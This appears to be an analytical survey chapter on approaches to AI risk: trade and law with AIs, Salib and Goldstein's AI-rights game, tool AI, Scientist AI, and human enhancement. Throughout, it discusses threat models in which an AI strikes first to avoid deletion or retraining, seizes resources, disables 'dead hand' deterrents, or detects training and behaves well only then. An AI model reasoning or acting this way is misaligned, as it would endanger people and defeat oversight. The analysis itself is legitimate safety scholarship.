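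An AI might try to avoid this by giving the specialist the goal of serving its employer. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be certain its job was finished and would keep gathering power in case someone needed it. But he leaves open whether an AI could improve itself as a single continuous agent that kept its original goal. If it could, or if it could align its successors, it would have no reason to fear them, so the earlier calculation would apply again and the AI would take everything.

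Gans's argument therefore holds only as long as alignment is too hard even for a superintelligence. An AI may well find it easier than people do. It could run more copies of itself, which would share its goal, or buy weapons, which have no goals to align. If researchers published a way to align AI, the paperclip maker could use it too.

The AI would not have to be sure that the specialist would be loyal. Suppose that trade would bring it 1% of the world's resources and a loyal specialist would bring it all of them. If it wants as many paperclips as possible on average, the gamble is worth taking whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1%. The AI in Gans's model does not take this gamble because it is certain that the specialist will take its resources.

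Gans also concludes that people can't be worse off if the AI acquires everything through voluntary trade. This doesn't follow, because trade between two parties can ruin a third. For example, someone who hauls goods by horse and cart can lose their living when their neighbours choose to hire a lorry instead.

### Would law and trade protect people?

Hanson has a more direct reason for thinking that people could live like pensioners in a rich economy run by AIs. His argument in *Prefer law to values* (2009) can be put like this:

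1. AIs with different goals will need law to keep the peace among themselves.
2. If the same law covers people, AIs can't rob people without weakening their own protection.
3. In such a rich economy, what people already own would keep them in comfort.
4. So people can live well among AIs that don't share their values.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson adds that older generations could pay younger ones, by contract, to preserve particular loyalties. He considers this easier and safer than the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of proving that an AI and all its descendants will keep benign values.

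The weak premise is that AIs can't rob people without endangering themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that the law holds only while a majority, weighted by power, stays committed to it. Such a majority might protect its own members and exclude people, as many human legal systems have protected some groups and not others. People are probably safe if law is stable today for reasons that would apply to any group of agents, but they may not be if its stability depends on human traits such as empathy and conformism.

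*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that trade is second best in any case, because an AI that wanted people to be happy would do far more for them than one that only traded with them.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, turn the legal approach into a detailed proposal. They would give AIs some of the rights that corporations have, namely to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They do this for the sake of human safety, whether or not AIs can suffer. At present an AI is the property of its developer, which has good reason to delete or retrain it if its goals are even slightly wrong. An AI that foresees this has reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict as a game, in which the AI's payoff comes first in each pair:

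| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI and people are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 1,000 rather than 0 if they attack, and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if they don't. People face the same choice, so both sides attack, although both would do better if neither did.

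Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. Giving the AI only a right not to be deleted is also unreliable. People would still make it work for them, but would have to treat it well enough that it preferred work to rebellion. The AI would need to end up with more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people with more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. A total of 5,000 is enough for both, but 3,999 is not. The AI would also have to trust people to keep a promise that costs them money.

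Trade is different because both sides gain. In the model, each exchange, such as computing time for a new vaccine, is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a successful surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

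These results involve people of broadly similar abilities, and the model is more fragile than it looks. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that people and perhaps AIs put on later gains. They say including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary, but this is true only if the discounting is very light. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and attacking is worth more. A 0.1% chance at each exchange that trade will collapse has the same effect. Peace is worth more than attacking only if the figure is below 0.06%.

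In the model, conquest also yields only a one-time gain, while peace yields gains that continue. In reality, an AI that had taken everything could keep producing by itself. It would have to gain more than that from peace, so people would need something worth buying.

### What would human work be worth?

Salib and Goldstein's answer relies on comparative advantage, the principle that you can benefit from hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. Suppose a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could complete their own tax return in half an hour. Paying an accountant $300 to do it would still leave them better off, because they could earn $500 from legal work in that time. Similarly, an AI might hire people for jobs it could do better itself, if its time or computing power were more valuable elsewhere.

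Comparative advantage ensures that people can earn more by trading than by working alone, but not that they can earn enough to live on. Suppose that a person needs three meals a day. In a day they can either grow one meal on a small plot or carry out four repairs to computer servers. The AI is much better at both jobs:

| | Meals per day | Repairs per day | Meals given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
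| Person | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| AI at first | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| AI after it improves at repairs | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |

At first, the AI gives up two meals for each repair it does itself, so it gains by hiring the person for less than two meals per repair. At 1.5 meals per repair, the person earns six meals a day and lives well.

Then the AI improves, and a repair costs it half a meal. The person still has the comparative advantage, because a repair costs them only a quarter of a meal. If the price falls to 0.4 meals, both sides still gain from trade. The person earns 1.6 meals a day instead of one, and the AI pays 1.6 meals for work that would have cost it two. But the person needs three meals a day, and would earn only two even if the AI gave up its entire gain.

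A self-interested AI will not pay more for work than it would cost to do the work itself. Salib and Goldstein hope that this cost will stay high, because a very capable AI may have such valuable uses for its computer chips that it can't spare them for repairs. People don't need chips to live, so feeding them wouldn't use up what the AI is short of. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this argument fails if the AI is short of something that people also need, such as energy. The AI would then do better to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". In the example, the improved AI gains at most one meal a day from trading with a person, while the food that keeps the person alive is worth three.

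Working horses were once in a similar position. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, whose account is reproduced in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, their numbers in England peaked only in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove the machinery, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled carts and canal boats, and worked in mines. The internal combustion engine finally pushed the value of their work below the cost of their feed.

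People have so far prospered alongside machines, as horses once did, but the example of horses shows that this can end quickly. Unlike horses, people own property, and Hanson's pensioners live on theirs rather than on wages. Their safety depends on whether AIs keep respecting the property of people whose work the AIs no longer need.

### Could people and AIs keep the peace?

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks that the search for control is probably a mistake in the first place. His argument runs roughly as follows:

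1. A superintelligence would be an intelligent agent in its own right, and trying to control it might bring about the very catastrophe that people fear.
2. People and the superintelligence would each be able to harm the other.
3. Agents who can harm each other have reason to find a way of living in peace.
4. So the problem is political rather than technological.

In Salib and Goldstein's game, the threat of deletion is part of what makes an attack attractive to the AI, which supports the worry about provoking a conflict. It is harder to say whether people could remain a threat to a superintelligence.

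In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. In general, if the AI would win with probability *p* and war would destroy a fraction *d* of everything, the AI expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting. The most that people can keep in a peace that the AI would accept is therefore 1 − *p*(1 − *d*).

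If an AI had even odds of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what was at stake, people could keep up to 60% of the total. If the AI were 99% sure to win, they could keep up to about 21%, because the war would still destroy 20%. But if it were 99% sure to win and the war would destroy only 1%, they could keep no more than about 2%. Mutual vulnerability therefore protects people only while they can make an AI victory uncertain or destructive.

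Salib and Goldstein mention one way to deter AIs from taking over, a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources the AIs value if they did. A superintelligence would have a strong motive to find and disable such a system, and the system might also go off by accident.

Peace is harder still if one side keeps getting stronger. People who expect to be helpless later have a reason to attack now, and the AI has a reason to expect that attack. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade can overcome this, but they would deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their affairs fully private. Somebody would have to enforce these limits against AIs that wanted to break them. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines and other penalties can deter it. This is plausible as long as the courts can overpower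 the AI.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection to integrating AGIs with society also applies to both the legal order and the political peace. Both rest on the same unstated assumption, since their enforcers would have to be AIs that were already safe.

Salib and Goldstein accept that giving rights to an AI would make no difference if it could overpower humanity with little loss to itself. "We are dead either way," they write. They expect rights to help mainly with AIs of roughly human ability, although they think some superintelligences might still need to trade with humans. They also accept that a law against creating dangerous AIs until alignment improves might be wise if it were feasible, but they look to rights because they see many political, strategic and practical obstacles to such a law.

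## Can AI be powerful without being an agent?

An AI with no goals of its own would have no reason to resist people, however intelligent it became. Some researchers therefore want developers to build advanced systems that answer questions, make predictions or do limited jobs, rather than agents, which pursue goals by choosing and taking a series of actions in the world.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

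Bostrom sorted superintelligent machines into four kinds. Suppose that a government wants to reduce deaths from malaria:

- An oracle answers questions. It could work out which measures would save the most lives, and people would decide what to do.
- A genie carries out one command and then waits for the next. It might deliver mosquito nets to every village and stop.
- A sovereign has a broad, lasting aim and acts freely to achieve it. If its aim were to reduce disease, it would decide for itself what to do about malaria.
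- A tool has no aim. It works like ordinary software, such as a route planner that displays several ways of reaching a town.

An oracle may still have the goal of answering questions well, and that could be enough to cause trouble. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several of Bostrom's worries, including that an oracle might manipulate people into asking easy questions or change the world to make it simpler to predict. Even an oracle that worked perfectly could give its operator immense power.

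An oracle is easy to isolate, and people can sometimes check its answers with little effort. Finding the prime factors of a huge number is hard, for example, but anyone with a computer can multiply them together to see whether they are right. However, few important questions have answers that are this easy to check. Sotala and Yampolskiy counted oracles among the most promising responses to AI risk in the medium term, but not in the long term.

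### Could a superintelligence work like a map?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting tool AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no reason to trick him into taking one. If he dislikes a route, he asks for another.

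*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of the two kinds of system. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. A system asked to prevent human suffering might come up with two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. A person using a tool would reject the first plan, but an agent might carry it out.

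Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, so they can leave out the execution. He expected general AI to take this form by default. He also thought such an AI might help so much with designing safe agents that earlier theories of how to design them would become unnecessary.

Yudkowsky replied that "explain it to the user" is easy to say in English but hard to program. The machine must select one explanation from a vast number, so its makers have to define a good one. Suppose they ask for a prediction that proves accurate and a plan that meets the user's request. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction proved accurate.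 If the makers ask for good results instead, the machine may say false things that lead to them.

He also doubted that people could check the most valuable answers. If a machine offers a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, the user can't confirm by reasoning alone that it will work. A laboratory could test the protein, but tests only reveal the harms somebody thinks to look for.

Yudkowsky concluded that building a superintelligent tool would take mostly the same skills as building a safe agent. His conclusion doesn't settle whether the tool would be safer. It clearly would be in one respect, because somebody would have a chance to stop a bad plan. But that protection weakens as tools improve, because people check a system less when they trust it more. Armstrong has also pointed out that a summary of a plan might leave out the one drawback that mattered to them.

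### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different way to do without a superintelligent agent. He describes a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded job, that could together do anything a general agent could. His main example is translation. A superb translation service might need to know a great deal about history, psychology and chemistry, but it would use this knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then its job would be finished.

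The obvious difficulty is that an intelligence explosion seems to require a machine that redesigns itself, and such a machine could become far more capable than the bounded services. Drexler answers that AI research is itself a set of jobs, which separate services could do. One service could propose new designs, another could train them, and others could test the results and compare them with what the client wanted. Better components would improve the research services, which would speed up the next round. The technology as a whole would improve itself, although no single system would. A translation program, for example, would not need to contain the machinery for developing AI.

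Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis to support his argument, since it allows a very intelligent system to have no goal beyond finishing a small task by a deadline. The drive to gather resources and avoid being switched off comes from goals that extend indefinitely into the future, and most services don't need such goals.

People would keep control through how they combine the services. Developers can restrict what information each component receives, how much computing power it has, and whether it remembers anything after a job. They can freeze a component once it has been tested. They can also have competing systems check each other's work, and Drexler thinks that collusion between such systems would be fragile if they differed enough. He would let basic research run fast with little supervision and concentrate human guidance on applications, where developers need to find out what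 the client wants anyway. In later work he called a similar arrangement an "open agency", in which some systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose, and further systems carry out the parts.

Drexler's forecast depends on his claim that agents with open-ended goals would offer little that services could not. He admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, and that services would make such agents easier to build. He expects someone to build a dangerous agent unless others actively prevent it, because many people want to. He hopes that by then the services will be strong enough to keep that agent in check.

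His forecast has been half right so far. AI helps build other AI, as when GPT-5.6 Sol trained Luna. But Sol is a general model, and it doesn't look much like a narrow service with one well-defined job.

### A scientist with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build a single powerful AI system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, called Scientist AI, which has two parts.

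The first part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data. It gives each theory a weight according to how well the theory predicts the data and how simple it is:

weight of theory ∝ P(data | theory) × 2<sup>−*L*</sup>

Here *L* is the length of the theory in bits. If two theories predict the data equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter theory gets 1,024 times the weight.

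The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and averages over the theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true. Suppose an AI agent proposes to change the settings at a waterworks. A theory with 90% of the weight implies a 1% chance of serious harm, and a theory with the other 10% implies a 40% chance. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%. If the waterworks accepts risks of up to 2%, it should block the change, even though a system that used only the theory with the most weight would have allowed it.

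Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI in this way as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems do. They also want it to help human scientists, and eventually to help people build superintelligence safely. Calculating the exact average would take far too long, so a neural network approximates it. With more computing power, the network should get closer to the right probabilities for its data and theories.

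Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence but very limited means, since it only reports probabilities. They expect it to have no goals for several reasons. Each question has one correct probability, given the data, so a fully trained system has no freedom to pick an answer for its effects. It also remembers nothing from one question to the next, which makes a long plan hard to pursue. A published forecast, such as one for an election, might fulfill itself. To prevent this, users can ask about an imaginary world in which nobody sees the answer.

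Ordinary language models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then to give answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures against this. The first, contextualisation, separates facts from claims. If a web page says that a drug is harmless, the training data record only that a certain author wrote this on a certain date. The system then has to explain why the author wrote it, and one possible explanation is that the drug is harmless. The second, consequence-invariance, means that developers never reward the system, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its answers.

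### How strong is the safety case?

Random variation in training could still produce a predictor that concealed dangers in a systematic way. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of this:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

If we sort randomly generated predictors into groups with similar levels of error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

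They expect *R* to be tiny because a catastrophe would require many false answers that fit together, and random errors rarely do. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training directly rewards a predictor for causing harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the inequality isn't reassuring without good estimates of both numbers. If training a very capable predictor tended to create an internal planner with its own aims, *C* might be a billion, and the limit would be 100%.

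Bengio and colleagues answer that the planner would have to either show up in the system's explanations or produce many coordinated false answers, which would count as errors in training. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of uncovering them. They also specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

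LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which presents the argument for general readers, explicitly limits the safety case to hidden goals in the predictor itself. Deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, and agents that people build on top of the predictor are outside its scope. LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In November 2026, Be Giant reported that LawZero was still building the honest AI.

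In a published experiment, LawZero researchers interfered with the internal signals of ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a passage of text. They blanked out some of the signals or added random noise during one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish blanking from noise. Developers have used blanking during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to tell whether it is in training. That would help a model behave well only during training. The experiment strengthens the case for finding an alternative to ordinary language models, but it doesn't test whether Scientist AI would work.

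### Where does the danger begin?

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the serious danger comes from systems that combine high levels of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of ability) and intelligence (skill at mental tasks). He would still let developers build "tool AI", his term for very capable systems that lack one of these properties and are kept controllable. He would use the law to stop developers from combining all three, partly through limits on compute.

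Three real systems show how the scheme might work in practice:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | Superhuman at its one task |
| Waymo's self-driving taxis | High on the road | Low | High at driving |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, when it trains another model | High | High | High, but uneven |

Aguirre's scheme would clearly permit AlphaFold and the taxis. Sol is close to the dangerous combination, although it is still weak at inventing new methods. Scientist AI would be intelligent and general but not autonomous, so the scheme would allow it.

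Sol is also the hardest of the three to classify, because its autonomy depends on how people use it. It has little autonomy when it answers one question at a time and a person decides what to do next, but a lot when it can run programs and keep working for days. The same network could therefore be used as a tool or as an agent, and a rule based only on the network would not distinguish between these uses.

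### Will agents win anyway?

Branwen argues that even if tools are safer, people will choose agents because they are more useful. For example, a driver using Google Maps wants to reach the destination without driving, and someone who asks for investment advice would usually rather have the profits.

A person in the loop also slows the system down. If human checks take up half the time of each decision in a trading system, making the software infinitely fast would only double the system's speed. A rival that removed the checks could go much faster. The person may eventually make the results worse too. In "advanced chess", people team up with computers. At first the human players contributed a lot, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mostly help by preparing openings.

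Branwen's technical argument is that systems learn better if they can choose what to do. Suppose a drug works only above a certain dose, somewhere between 0 and 1 gram, and each test shows whether one dose works. A researcher who picks doses at random needs around a thousand tests to locate the threshold to within about a thousandth of a gram. A researcher who always tests the middle of the remaining range halves it every time and needs only ten. Similarly, AlphaGo reached professional level at Go by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

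Branwen adds that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose only to answer. So the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps.

This argument is about ability, not safety. Many of the choices Branwen describes also take place inside the computer, such as which part of a picture to examine or how long to work on a problem, and a system can make them without having goals for the outside world. Bengio and colleagues would let Scientist AI search for good theories and design experiments, with no agent to carry them out. Somebody still has to do the experiments, though, and a laboratory run by an agent would probably finish first, so the economic argument is harder to answer than the technical one.

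Drexler disagrees about the economics because he thinks buyers want particular services and a company gains little by letting a machine set its strategy. He may be right about the most important decisions, but a company can make those itself and still gain a lot by letting agents carry them out.

The market has moved toward agents, as Branwen argued it would. For several years language models were very general but hardly acted, much as Karnofsky had predicted. Aguirre reports that the large companies then put vast resources into autonomy and informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and the move to AI coding that Clark saw at leading laboratories both fit this trend. Even LawZero is researching ways to extend its predictor into agents, though with its guardrail attached.

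### How easily does a predictor become an agent?

Anyone with access to a good predictor can turn it into an agent with a short program, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge:

1. Ask the predictor what a skilled agent with a certain goal would do next.
2. Carry out the answer automatically.
3. Give the predictor the results and ask again.

The predictor still has no goals or memory of its own. The program supplies both, and the whole system behaves like an agent. If the predictor is superintelligent, the system may be too.

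The developers could use a guardrail to block dangerous answers, including dangerous steps in such a loop. But someone who stole a copy of the predictor could remove the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that technical measures alone can't deal with these risks, and call for laws and international treaties.

They also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A guardrail for a superintelligent agent would thus have to be superintelligent itself, and people would have to know that it was honest. Making it honest might well be easier than giving an agent good aims, because honesty is a narrower target than everything people value. But it would still mean solving part of the control problem directly, a step that the plan to guard superintelligent agents leaves unstated.

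Tool AI avoids the control problem only as long as nobody builds a superintelligent agent. Predictors and bounded services that stayed below superintelligence could still bring many of the benefits of AI. But a laboratory that chooses not to build a superintelligent agent can't stop its competitors, who have strong commercial reasons to go further and can use the same predictors to do it. Tool AI therefore depends on a rule against building such agents. It could also make that rule easier to agree on, because people would give up less by obeying it.

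## Could people be enhanced to keep up with machines?

People could also try to close the gap with machines by improving humans, though the proposals have different aims. Supporters of biological enhancement, mostly by choosing or altering embryos' genes, hope to raise people clever enough to solve the control problem. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, wants to connect brains to computers so that ordinary people can keep up with AI. Brain emulation, or copying a human mind into software, could serve either purpose. It could also replace machine superintelligence if copied people became the most capable minds.

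### Choosing embryos

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and implants one of the embryos. Before implantation, it can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The parents then pick the embryo with the highest score. Since the embryos are siblings, the gain depends on how much siblings differ in the trait and how much of that difference the score predicts.

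Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated the gain for intelligence. They supposed that a score could measure the genetic differences between siblings perfectly, and that these differences have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 7.5 IQ points. The average gain over a random choice is then

gain = *k* × 7.5

where *k* is how many standard deviations the best embryo is above the average one. For ten embryos *k* is about 1.54, so the gain is 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) compares this to the difference between a clerical job and a professional one.

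Real scores are much less accurate, especially within families. A score partly reflects upbringing, because educated parents pass on both their genes and a home full of books. Siblings share the home, so that part of the score is no help in choosing between them. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* takes its figures from a large study of siblings. At best, a score of the usual kind could explain 14% of the variation in IQ, and the scores then available explained 4.9%. Siblings have half the genetic variance of the whole population, so the best possible score would have a spread among embryos of 15 × √(0.14 ÷ 2), or about 4 points instead of 7.5. The formula then gives these average gains in IQ points:

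| Embryos | Perfect score | Best possible score, from sibling data | Scores then available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

Even ten embryos is optimistic, since *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the typical number at about five, and some of those fail to implant or miscarry. After allowing for these losses, it estimates that selection using the genetic scores available in 2016 would have added less than one IQ point.

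Companies already sell embryo selection for intelligence. Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of intelligence alongside tests for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported in November 2026 that the company projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the highest would gain about seven points over a random choice, slightly more than the sibling data support. Heliospect's earlier service offered three to seven points, according to *How to Make Superbabies*.

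Recent research supports polygenic scores but not strong claims about using them to select embryos. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, from December 2025, found that people three standard deviations above the average score did one to two standard deviations better cognitively and educationally as adults. But only about one person in 740 scores that high, and one couple's embryos cover a much narrower range. In September 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* examined scores for breast cancer risk. It warned that polygenic scores work less well among relatives and that nobody has fully tested them in embryos. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) suggested that policymakers consider prohibiting the practice, though they might later allow it for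 serious diseases.

A small average gain could still produce many more exceptional people. Among 100,000 children, about 135 would normally have an IQ above 145. If selection raised the average by six points, about 470 would. That might help a field as small as AI safety, but only if a great many parents took part. High IQ alone also doesn't make someone a good researcher.

### Repeated selection and gene editing

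Much larger gains would require several generations of selection before any child is born. Shulman and Bostrom describe a procedure called iterated embryo selection:

1. Choose the embryos with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, within six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains are large enough, then implant an embryo.

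They estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each generation would add at most 65 IQ points over five generations and 130 over ten. Those figures again assume a perfect genetic score, and adjusting for the sibling data would roughly halve them. They also go beyond the range where IQ is meaningful, since the scale ranks people against each other and nobody has ever scored 230 on a sound test.

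The main obstacle is the second step, because scientists have not yet made working human sperm and eggs from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from them.

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it would not be limited to the variants the parents carry. But editors would need to know which variants affect intelligence, and a genetic score can work without identifying them. It often relies on markers that don't affect intelligence but tend to be inherited with variants that do, so editing a marker would do nothing even though selecting embryos by it helps. Each variant also adds very little, so editors would have to change hundreds of them safely. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* says that current methods can make only a few distinct edits, and that any edit may damage the cell. The start-up Preventive raised about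 $30 million in 2025 to study embryo editing, but its stated aim is to prevent disease.

### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain and translates them into commands or speech. In October 2026 Neuralink reported that a user had controlled a cursor by thought at 11.32 bits per second (Antipov, *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, 2026). *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (Tesla North, 2026) puts the rate for able-bodied people using a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second.

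Implants that produce speech are improving too. One participant in a Neuralink trial, who has the paralysing disease ALS, produced 75 words a minute in the first week, with errors in 5.8% of words (凤凰网, *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破*, 2026). That is about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Another patient has used an implant independently for two years (Constantin, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, 2026). Paradromics, a rival company, claims more than 200 bits per second in *Think Fast*. It measured how well its device could identify sounds from the brain activity of sheep that heard them, not how fast a person can express thoughts.

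Brain-computer interfaces can transform the lives of people who can't move or speak, but they don't make anyone more intelligent. A Neuralink user can now point about as fast as a healthy person, which is no improvement for healthy people trying to keep up with AI. Once the connection is fast enough, the limit is how quickly the user can decide where to point or what to say.

Bostrom doubts that implants will lead to superintelligence for similar reasons. *SRG 4*, a reading group's notes on his book, summarises his argument that surgery is risky, the existing senses are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere. For example, the eyes take in a page of text much faster than the reader can understand it. People also couldn't simply download knowledge from one another, because each brain represents concepts differently.

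A fast enough connection might let a person draw on a superintelligent AI as if it were part of their own mind. The AI would then do most of the thinking, and the person would have to trust what it told them. This plan therefore depends on someone first making the AI safe. Sotala and Yampolskiy count merging with machines among the promising responses for the medium term, but not for the long term.

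### Copying a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which only produces similar behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If you asked it about a childhood event that the diary didn't mention, it would probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or say that it couldn't. This matters for safety because a convincing imitation of a kind person may not share that person's motives.

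Making an emulation takes three main steps:

1. Record the activity of neurons in living brains, to learn how they behave.
2. Preserve a brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them, and use software to trace the wiring.
3. Build a computer model of the neurons and their connections, adjust it to match the recordings, and attach it to a real or simulated body.

Progress depends heavily on the size of the brain:

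| Animal | Wiring | Most activity recorded at once | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | About ten complete maps | About half of the neurons | Basic behaviour in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of adult brains | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain photographed, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Eye control and responses to moving scenery |
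| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons, or 1% | Pieces of cortex, with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Tests at nearly full scale, with simplified neurons |

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten criteria and found none that did well on all ten. Even for the worm, whose wiring scientists first mapped in 1986, nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy must include.

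Images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, although compression might reduce this by a factor of up to 128. In recent zebrafish work, tracing each neuron cost about $100. At that price, tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion.

Running the copy looks easier. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3 to 4 million FLOP per second. If human neurons needed the same, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes and up to about 340 million billion FLOP per second. Holding it in memory would take 4,500 to 9,000 of the highest-memory AI chips of 2025, and large data centres have many more. Human neurons may well need more memory, and the chips would have to exchange data fast enough, but the biggest obstacle is limited knowledge of the brain. Researchers probably won't be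 able to record the activity of every neuron in a living mammal for the foreseeable future, so they would have to learn to infer what neurons do from their structure.

### Would copies come before AI?

Hanson argued in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, that brain emulation might arrive before other human-level AI because it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. A programmer can run an old video game on a new computer by imitating the old machine's chips, without understanding how the game works, and engineers might copy a brain in the same way by modelling its cells. Hanson expected emulated workers to multiply until their wages fell close to the cost of running them, while people who owned property could grow rich.

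Emulating human brains first would give the world minds with familiar motives before it had to deal with alien ones. But Bostrom pointed out that the emulations would still face the control problem when someone later built a more capable AI from scratch. He also worried that the research might never produce faithful copies. Scientists who learned how the brain learns could put the same methods into an AI without copying anyone's character. That would take much less detail than an emulation, so it would probably come first. *Biological superintelligence* presents AI with a brain-like design as a solution to AI safety, but such an AI wouldn't necessarily have human values.

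AI has since advanced, without copying a brain, much faster than emulation has. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. AI could speed up their research, but the more of the work AI has to do, the less likely emulation is to come first.

### Is there enough time?

A child from an embryo chosen today would turn 20 in about 2047 and would still need years of training. If the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells happened in 2033, and ten six-month rounds of iterated selection began straight away, the child would not turn 20 until about 2059. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect AI to match the best humans between 2030 and 2035. Enhanced children would grow up in time only if AI progress were much slower than that or people stopped it.

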